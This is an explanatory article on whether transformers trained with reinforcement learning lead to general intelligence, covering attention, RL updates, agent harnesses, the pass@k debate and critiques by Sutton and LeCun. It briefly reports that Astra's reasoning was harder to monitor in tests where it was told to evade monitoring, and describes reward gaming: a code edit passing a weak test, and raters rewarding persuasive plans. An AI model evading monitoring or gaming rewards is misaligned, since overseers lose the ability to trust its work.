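# Are transformer models trained with reinforcement learning a path to general intelligence?

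## How does a transformer trained with reinforcement learning work?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and uses all of it to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are transformers. Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. As of 2026, models built this way write software, help prove new theorems and operate computers. Some executives and researchers say these models already are artificial general intelligence (AGI) or lead directly to it, while others think the design lacks something essential.

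One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 3 September 2026. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its users and developers intend). "GPT" stands for generative pre-trained transformer, but the announcement doesn't give the model's size or internal layout, so the account below follows the general transformer design.

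GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the older Astra as OpenAI's newest flagship on 17 November. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model scores 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. Mynavi News reported in *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) that it scored 62 on the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already talking about the company's next class of models on 1 December, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). The older Astra is still the more useful example because OpenAI's president tied his claim about AGI to it.

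### From a request to the next token

Suppose a user asks a model to complete the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. The usual method is byte-pair encoding (Roitman, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word several.

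Each token then becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At this point the vector for "it" carries no information about trophies or suitcases. Attention is the operation that brings this information in. For every token the model computes three more vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector by three learned tables of numbers. To update "it", the model compares the query of "it" with the key of every token up to that point, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1. It then adds up the values in proportion to those shares:

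output for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmax over j ≤ i of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. If the key of "trophy" matches the query of "it" well, "trophy" gets a large share and much of its value goes into the vector for "it". A smaller network then processes each vector separately. These two steps repeat through dozens of layers, each with its own learned numbers. The model's weights are all of its learned numbers.

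At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If "big" scores 5.0, "large" 4.3 and "small" 2.3, and we ignore the rest, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%. The software around the network then uses these probabilities to draw one token at random. It can make the top token more likely by first dividing the scores by a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 80%, 20% and 0.4%. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the network computes probabilities for the next one. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds of this.

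The context window limits how much text can influence the next token. Astra's window is 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and up to 128,000 for output, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. That is nearly 800,000 English words, using the common rule of thumb of three quarters of a word per token.

### Where the weights come from

The weights start out as random numbers, so at first the model produces gibberish. Pretraining adjusts them by repeating a single exercise over trillions of tokens. The training program gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "big" and the model gave it 64%, the loss is about 0.45. If the model gave it only 2%, the loss is about 3.9. The program then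 calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and moves all of them slightly in that direction.

Nobody labels the data by hand, because the text itself supplies the answers. To predict the last line of a worked calculation well, or the name of the culprit at the end of a detective story, a model has to learn a good deal about arithmetic and about detective stories. How deep this knowledge goes is disputed. Pretraining certainly produces a model that continues text, but the likely continuation of a question on the web may well be another question. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by the same prediction method from examples of requests with good responses.

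Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and its terms are easiest to explain with a game. The state is the situation the system faces, such as a chess position. An action is a move. The reward is a number, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. Nobody has to show the system the right move, as long as there is a way to score the outcome.

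A language model fits this scheme almost unchanged. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the transformer, because it already computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The reward usually comes at the end of the answer. If a program can check the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running tests on code, researchers call the reward verifiable. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, human raters or a second model score the answer.

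A typical training step goes like this. The model makes eight attempts at one mathematics problem, and because it draws tokens at random the attempts differ. Two reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, and six get 0, so the average is 0.25. The program then changes the weights in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(attempt | problem)

where R is the reward of an attempt, b the average of 0.25, π the policy, and ∇ log π the direction in weight space that makes this attempt more probable. The two correct attempts get a factor of +0.75 and become more likely. The six wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. Widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimization, to which Roitman gives a chapter, add a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

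If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A network with random weights would in practice never produce a valid proof, so this kind of training could not get started. Pretraining comes first because it produces a policy that succeeds at least occasionally.

### Reasoning before answering

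A standard transformer sends the text through the same fixed stack of layers for each new token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or an olympiad problem. It can use more computation on a hard problem by producing more tokens. Writing out intermediate steps helps because the model can attend to them when producing all later tokens. If attempts that include a check halfway through reach the right answer more often than those that don't, rewarding only the final answer will make checking more common, even without a rule about checking.

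*GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with the model, states that the company's reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, and that through RL they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card's short section on training does not name the algorithm or the tasks that the reward came from. Developers can set Astra's reasoning effort to one of five levels, from "low" to "max". They cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

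The model generates its chain of thought through the loop described above, like any other output, and the text is an incomplete record of what the network computes. In tests where the model was instructed to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps.

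### How a harness makes an agent

The model described so far is only a program that takes in text (Astra also accepts images) and puts out text, so it cannot open a file. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it input and carries out its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. In its account, the harness builds the prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and keeps track of state. It also runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

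A programmer might ask an agent to fix a failing test that requires an averaging function to return 0 for an empty list.

1. The harness assembles a text from its standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each, and the programmer's request. It passes this text to the model.
2. The model produces some reasoning, to the effect that the error message should come first, and then a short line in the agreed format that names the tool for running tests. For the model this line is just more tokens.
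3. The harness recognises the format, runs the tests on a real computer and appends the result to the text: division by zero, line 12.
4. The model starts again from the longer text. It now produces a call to open the file, and the harness appends the contents, which show that the function divides by the length of the list.
5. The model produces an edit that handles the empty list, and the harness saves it. Another call runs the tests, and they pass.
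6. The model produces a closing message with no tool call in it, and the harness ends the loop.

Developers can apply reinforcement learning to this whole sequence, rewarding the model when the test passes. The reward is only as reliable as the test. For example, an edit that makes the function return 0 for every list would also pass if no other test covered ordinary lists.

Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt their policy. In the example, the feedback was the error message, which led to line 12. The weights did not change, so the adaptation came entirely from new text in the context window. Researchers call this in-context learning.

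The same weights can also be used in several harnesses. OpenAI runs Astra in Codex, its software development tool, and in always-on agents called "dots". Cognition has put the same model into the harness of its coding agent, Devin. Any agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

### What lasts

The model carries no information from one token to the next beyond what the text and the weights determine. Servers store the keys and values of earlier tokens to save time, but they could recompute them. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore call language models "memory-less functions". Ten minutes into a task, an agent has information about that task only because the harness has included it in the model's input again.

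This works until the context window is full. The standard remedy is compaction, which replaces the long working history with a shorter record. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, used compaction to work for more than a day in the company's internal tests, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can code for over a day*. OpenAI concedes that each compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. For Astra, it introduced an alternative in Codex that was experimental at launch. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

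| | Next step of the task | When the window is full | New session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Text in the context window | Stays and grows | Harness must shorten or move it | Gone, unless the harness reloads it |
| Notes and logs in the harness | Available | Available | Depends on the harness |
| Files that the agent edited | Stay | Stay | Stay |

If the programmer opens a new session the next morning, the repaired file will still be on the disk, but the agent's failed attempts won't affect the model's output unless the harness saved a note about them and loads it.

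A model's weights change only during training, and ordinary use involves no training. OpenAI gives Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, four months before its release, so the model can get information about later events only through its context window. According to a third-party data sheet also titled *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Methods that let a model keep learning after release, known as continual learning, are a separate field of research.

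### The claim in dispute

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at Astra's launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether this model meets the definition. Whether it does depends largely on which definition they use. OpenAI's research pages describe AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which doesn't specify how many problems or what kinds. A more demanding working definition is AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

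By that standard, people disagree mainly about memory, persistence and agency. A person who repairs a program gets slightly better at the job, while a model with fixed weights keeps only the text its harness saved, and critics doubt that this text is an adequate substitute for learning. Persistence means keeping memory, commitments and direction over a long task or across separate sessions, and it is uncertain how well an agent can do this when its record of the work has been summarised several times. Agency is the capacity to act towards goals. In the example, the programmer supplied the goal and the harness kept the loop running, but people who agree on these facts still disagree about whether general intelligence requires a system to have its own goals.

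## Does reinforcement learning give a model new abilities or bring out ones it already has?

Reinforcement learning raises language models' scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about how it does so. Some think the model already learned the necessary reasoning in pretraining, and that the rewards only make it use that reasoning more often. If so, pretraining would limit what the finished model can do. Others think a model can acquire new abilities through trial and error, as programs that play Go have done. If they are right, more reinforcement learning could take a model well beyond what it learned from its pretraining text.

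Most of the experiments described here use models with at most 32 billion weights. OpenAI and its competitors publish little about how they train their models, so applying the results to a system like GPT-6 Astra involves some guesswork.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like the training step with eight attempts at one mathematics problem, it compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, but it then also divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the attempt changes the weights:

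advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With 2 correct attempts out of 8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only 1 of the 8 attempts were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65.

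The model learns nothing from a group in which all 8 attempts fail, even if one attempt went wrong only in the last line. How often this happens depends on the starting model. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, all 8 fail about 10% of the time. At 2%, they all fail about 85% of the time, and at 1 in 10,000, it would take about 1,250 groups on average to get one success.

### Counting successes over many attempts

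To find out whether training has added an ability, researchers need to know what the model could do before. A single attempt is a poor guide, because a model may solve a problem only occasionally. They therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.02, the model has a 2% chance of solving the problem in one attempt (pass@1) and about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Researchers don't know p exactly, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n.

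RL can raise a model's average pass@1 on a benchmark while lowering its average pass@256. For example, a base model (the model before RL) might solve each of two problems in 2% of attempts, which gives an average pass@1 of 2% and an average pass@256 of 99%. If the trained model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

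Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and LLaMA families with versions trained by RL on mathematics. They made similar comparisons for code and for problems with images, mostly starting from fine-tuned models. With one attempt per problem, the RL models scored much higher. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version with 128 attempts.

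In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others and on a separate set, MATH500. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
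| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of AIME24, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, only one of which the base model did not solve.

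With so many attempts, a model can guess the right number despite bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. So lucky guesses don't explain much of the result, at least on GSM8K.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that the reasoning of RL models is bounded by what the base model can already produce. The paper's explanation is that text allows too many possible actions for a model to explore from scratch, so its attempts stay close to what pretraining made likely, and rewards can reinforce only those attempts. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect in the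 paper's tests. A distilled model of similar size clearly beat its base model whether they were given few or many attempts at each problem, presumably because the stronger model supplied new solutions.

The conclusion is stronger than the results support. After 150 steps, GRPO had lost less than one point at k = 256 on Omni-MATH and gained one on MATH500. In a comparison of six algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test. The clear losses came later, between steps 150 and 450, when pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training set but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test set. This looks a lot like ordinary overtraining on the 2,000 training problems.

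### When training reaches new problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model. Liu and colleagues report in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, that it can. Zhang and colleagues write in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) that ProRL's gains were large on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models do badly on. *BroRL* (2025) proposes making many more attempts per problem instead of training for longer. In its simulations, making many attempts prevented training from reducing the probability of correct answers missing from the sample.

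Zhang and colleagues thought that the two camps were testing different kinds of problem. Nobody knows exactly what is in a commercial model's pretraining text, so they trained their own small transformers, with 100 million weights each, entirely on generated arithmetic stories. The stories, some about animals in a zoo, needed 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO with problems of varying length and tested the models on problems of up to 20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

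On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to improve. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128 on longer problems, by as much as 42%. The base model usually failed these training problems but sometimes solved them. Training on problems that were much too easy or hard did not work reliably, which fits the way GRPO computes advantages.

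This explains much of the disagreement. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that is common on the web, and a base model given hundreds of attempts does well on them, so they can't reveal much new ability. But the models in this experiment had already learned each operation in pretraining, and RL only had to teach them to carry out longer chains of operations.

When a problem takes many steps, making each step more reliable can greatly raise a model's success rate. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a 20-step problem in 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%, of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only about 1%, so an experimenter would call the problem unsolvable. If the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of single attempts and practically always within 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls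 the exponential drop in success as steps are added the multiplicative barrier, and argues that models overcome it by improving abilities they already have. Whether to call the result a new ability seems to me a matter of taste, because before training the model could do each step but not the whole task.

Putting different skills together is harder than repeating one. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues trained models to compose functions, feeding the output of one into the next. According to Zhang and colleagues, RL let these models handle new combinations that the base model could not. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports mixed results on a task where the model had to solve several small algebra problems in a row and carry each result forward. RL extended the skill to chains of three to five problems when the model's fine-tuning examples included chains of two, but it brought no improvement when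 they included no chains, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

*OMEGA* (2025) also found that RL improved individual skills much more than combinations of them. For instance, it raised accuracy on one pattern-matching skill from 6% to 22% but didn't improve it on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

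Better training problems can improve the results of RL. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems into chains, so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. For a model with 4 billion weights, accuracy on chains of three was 40% after RL on single problems and 69% after RL on chains of two. For a model with 30 billion weights, it was 58% and 78%. These gains are large, and the test chains were longer than any in the training data. But the scores are averages rather than pass@k at a large k, so the gains could still come from more reliable use of old skills.

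### Replications in 2026

Researchers can study this question more closely in chess, because a program can list every legal move and calculate the probability a model gives to each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then on generated lines of analysis, and finally with RL on puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models.

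A model will choose a move with a probability of 4% about once in 25 attempts. If a puzzle requires three such moves in a row, the model's chance of solving it is 0.0064% in one attempt and under 2% in 256 attempts (pass@256). Here too, making rare steps more likely can make a whole problem solvable in a practical number of attempts. But RL widened the models' search more than it deepened it, and they still had trouble with lines longer than five moves.

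In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured pass@k for k up to 1,024 on ordinary language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics plus code moved Qwen's pass@1024 in opposite directions. Whether training raises or lowers pass@1024 therefore depends on the model, the training data and the test, so a study of one combination can't establish a general rule.

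They also compared the methods Qwen used before and after RL, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a method found in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the RL answers used binary search, which is faster.

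However, a method that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing among sixteen answers. Cheng and colleagues prove for a simplified model that RL can widen or narrow pass@k just by changing how often the model chooses each of a fixed set of strategies. So a rise in pass@1024 does not prove that a new strategy exists.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the most direct case that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities. It finds that training makes a fair number of the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts solvable. Other problems stop being solvable, so the total can fall even though the model has learned to solve new ones. When training updates used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts)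 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

I find the last result more convincing than the count of newly solved problems. If the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Given another 256 attempts, it would solve about 23% of such problems. Some problems counted as newly solved are therefore ones the base model missed by chance, and the only way to find out how many is to sample from it again.

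Problems that a model can no longer solve after RL can matter in practice, because a programmer's agent can run tests on 256 attempts and keep one that passes, which makes even a 2% success rate useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot, since a higher pass@1 hides these losses. As recently as November, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) described the view that RL amplifies existing behaviour as prominent, but cautioned that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model contains.

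On current evidence, RL extends the set of tasks a model can complete, mainly by making familiar steps reliable and joining them into longer chains. I have not seen a convincing case of it supplying a basic skill that pretraining or fine-tuning had left out entirely. This limits RL as a path to AGI less than it may sound, because pretraining covers an enormous number of basic skills.

### Beyond mathematics and code

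Most of the work people do has no answer key. If RL on mathematics made a model better at reasoning in general, companies could train models on checkable problems and expect them to produce better legal advice or business plans as well.

Gains from reinforcement learning in one subject transfer unevenly to others. Cheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen and Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on coding, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both improved in mathematics, but on many of the other tests one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its results on every test. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions caused more forgetting overall than reinforcement learning, though the fine-tuned Qwen beat both reinforcement learning versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level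 science questions.

In their theory, training on one kind of problem also makes the successful strategies more likely on other problems the model treats as similar. This helps if those strategies work on the new problems, but if a different strategy is needed, training has made it less likely. A habit of checking results would probably help with almost any problem, whereas a habit of turning every question into an equation would help with only some.

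RL also needs pretraining to include some examples of a subject before it can extend a skill to it. Zhang and colleagues put their arithmetic stories in a second setting, with the same operations but different surface details. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to carry the small models' skill over to it. At 1%, with only the simplest two-operation examples, RL produced models that could solve problems of 20 operations in the new setting. This is encouraging for common subjects, since web text includes at least simple examples of most of them, but less so for a company's unwritten procedures, which web text is unlikely to cover.

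None of this tests tasks whose success is hard to check. GPQA-Diamond differs greatly in content from a mathematics exam, but its questions are multiple choice. Nobody can score a five-year business plan against an answer key. Developers can have human raters or another model score it, but training then rewards whatever the rater scores highly, which can be a persuasive plan rather than a sound one.

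Even in arithmetic, if only the final answer is checked, a model can receive the full reward for a correct number reached through invalid steps. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by also rewarding correct intermediate steps, which raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems of 15 to 20 operations. They could check the steps because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step. But the intermediate steps of a business plan are about as hard to judge as the result.

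A decent counterargument is that many open-ended jobs contain checkable parts. A report on a company's finances involves arithmetic, searching for documents and quoting them correctly, and a model can practise all of these with verifiable rewards. I expect some improvement from that. The experiments on mathematics and code don't show whether it also improves the model's judgement about which numbers matter.

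### What more compute buys

Developers would like to know in advance how far a longer training run will take them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate R to an S-shaped curve of the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls the steepness of the curve. With R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 1, the model scores 40% at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. In the experiments, curves fitted to the early part of training came close to the final result.

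A ceiling is hard to detect before performance gets close to it, though. Over the middle of its range, a curve that levels off looks almost like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts for mathematics held up well at almost twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

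How well a model can perform after RL can also depend on the starting model. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with lower pretraining loss performed better after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL, and a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematical text followed the same pattern. From a fitted law, they estimate that the best share of total compute for RL is about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Pretraining and RL complement each other in this setting, and it is best to increase both when more compute is available.

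The question is also unsettled outside language models. In the Google DeepMind study *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used smaller runs to predict results in two video games at up to 100 times the compute. They had to compare agents by a chess-style rating because raw game scores rose too unevenly to forecast. But they argue against expecting a scaling law in every RL environment.

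### How much one reward can teach

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that RL on language models is inefficient because a model learns from every token of text in pretraining, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the result was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford Martin AIGI, he estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

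A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and only if success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 2%, the average is about 0.14 bits. An agent's task can run to a million tokens, and a single reward for the whole task still carries at most one bit. Cheng and colleagues' main training runs used 200 steps with 512 problems each and 16 attempts per problem, about 1.6 million attempts in all. The rewards therefore contain at most 1.6 million bits, or roughly 200 kilobytes, which is less than many photograph files.

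Those runs still changed the models considerably. One reason is that choosing among strategies a model already has takes little information. Ten bits are enough to single out one of 1,000 strategies for a kind of problem, while adding a new body of chemistry knowledge to the weights would take far more. Ord's argument therefore fits well with the evidence that RL mostly selects and strengthens existing abilities, but it doesn't imply that the effect on performance must be small.

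Some bits are also more useful than others for learning a task. Much of the information in web text is about which synonym an author preferred, while a reward measures success at the task. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess through self-play, with only the result of each game as its reward, and became stronger than any human. But it also used a search procedure that supplied a training target for every move, and language models usually have no equivalent.

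Ord bases a separate argument on benchmark results for OpenAI's early reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference (longer reasoning when the model is in use) takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. The web version, *How well does RL scale*, extends this to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and other estimates equate such a step with 1,000 times more inference. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, an equivalent step would take 1,000,000 times more RL. Early gains were affordable because companies had started with so little RL. He expects that most later gains will have to come from longer and more expensive reasoning.

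Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so reasoning that is expensive now need not stay so. It also considers the data on RL scaling thin. I agree, since a ratio of 10,000 to 100 from a few of one company's models is a weak basis for forecasting a millionfold increase in cost. Developers can also change the method instead of scaling up the same one a millionfold.

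One such change is to give rewards during a task, not just at the end. This is fairly easy when the task is writing a program, because each component can have its own tests. It is much harder for a month-long project, because somebody has to judge in the second week whether the work is going well, and a wrong judgment would reinforce the wrong behavior.

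## Why do Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun think language models are the wrong starting point?

Richard Sutton invented several of the main methods of reinforcement learning, and Yann LeCun pioneered the neural networks that read handwriting and recognise images. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and both think a system that begins by predicting text is a poor foundation for general intelligence, however much reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Sutton objects that such a system learns from people instead of from the world. LeCun argues that a method for predicting words doesn't carry over to continuous data such as video. Complexity theorists have added the mathematical objection that a transformer can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces a token.

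### Learning from people or from the world

Sutton set out his case in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. It comes down to four premises.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and for that a system has to know what will happen if it acts.
2. Pretraining on text teaches a model what a person would say, which is a different kind of knowledge.
3. An action is right or wrong only relative to a goal. A text predictor has no goal in the world, so nothing in its normal use can show that it was wrong.
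4. Nobody can teach a system everything in advance, so it has to go on learning throughout its life.

He concludes that researchers should start with an agent that acts, observes what follows and adjusts.

If a user asks how long to bake a cake, a language model might answer 40 minutes, as most recipes do. But the user's oven runs hot, and the cake burns. The kind of learner Sutton wants would have predicted a finished cake, observed a burnt one and revised its knowledge of that oven. The language model's weights are the same the next day. Language models' successes in mathematics don't change Sutton's mind, because in mathematics a system only has to work out the consequences of rules it already has, while an agent has to find out how ovens and customers behave.

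Sutton's kind of reinforcement learning also has a standard answer to the month-long project, in which somebody has to judge in the second week whether the work is going well. The agent learns a value function V, which estimates how much reward is still to come from any situation. After each step, the training program computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward at this step, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after it, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In a chess game with γ = 1, the agent might put its chance of winning at 50%, take a piece, and then put it at 60%. That makes δ equal to +0.1, and the program strengthens the move immediately, without waiting for the end of the game. This is temporal difference learning. Sutton thinks the founder of a start-up with a payoff ten years away learns in much the same way.

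Sutton expects most learning to come from observations, so he is less worried by Ord's point that a reward carries very little information. His proposed agent has a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out the agent's current situation, and a transition model that predicts the result of each possible action. Every observation can correct the transition model, even when no reward comes with it.

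The weak spot is the value function. An agent that has never seen a company succeed has little basis for estimating, in a new company's second week, whether it will succeed. People in that position rely heavily on what others have told them.

### The era of experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes what such agents might look like. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In the essay, an agent has one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and it acts through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Its rewards come from the measured consequences of its actions. If an expert reads a cake recipe and scores it, the reward reflects the expert's opinion, and the agent can't discover a recipe that the expert would underrate. If somebody eats the cake and reports how it tasted, Silver and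 Sutton call the reward "grounded", even though it still comes from a human.

Their main example is a health assistant that reads a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. When a user asks to get fitter, a neural network combines these signals into a reward for that goal. The assistant uses a world model to predict how recommending a gym or a podcast would change the user's sleep and heart rate, so it can compare plans before suggesting one. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback adjusts the reward network.

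That last step matters because measured signals are easy to game. The essay proposes exam results as a reward for a language tutor, and a tutor trained that way may well learn to teach to the exam. Silver and Sutton rely on user feedback to catch these problems, so their approach still involves human judgement, though users judge results rather than proposals.

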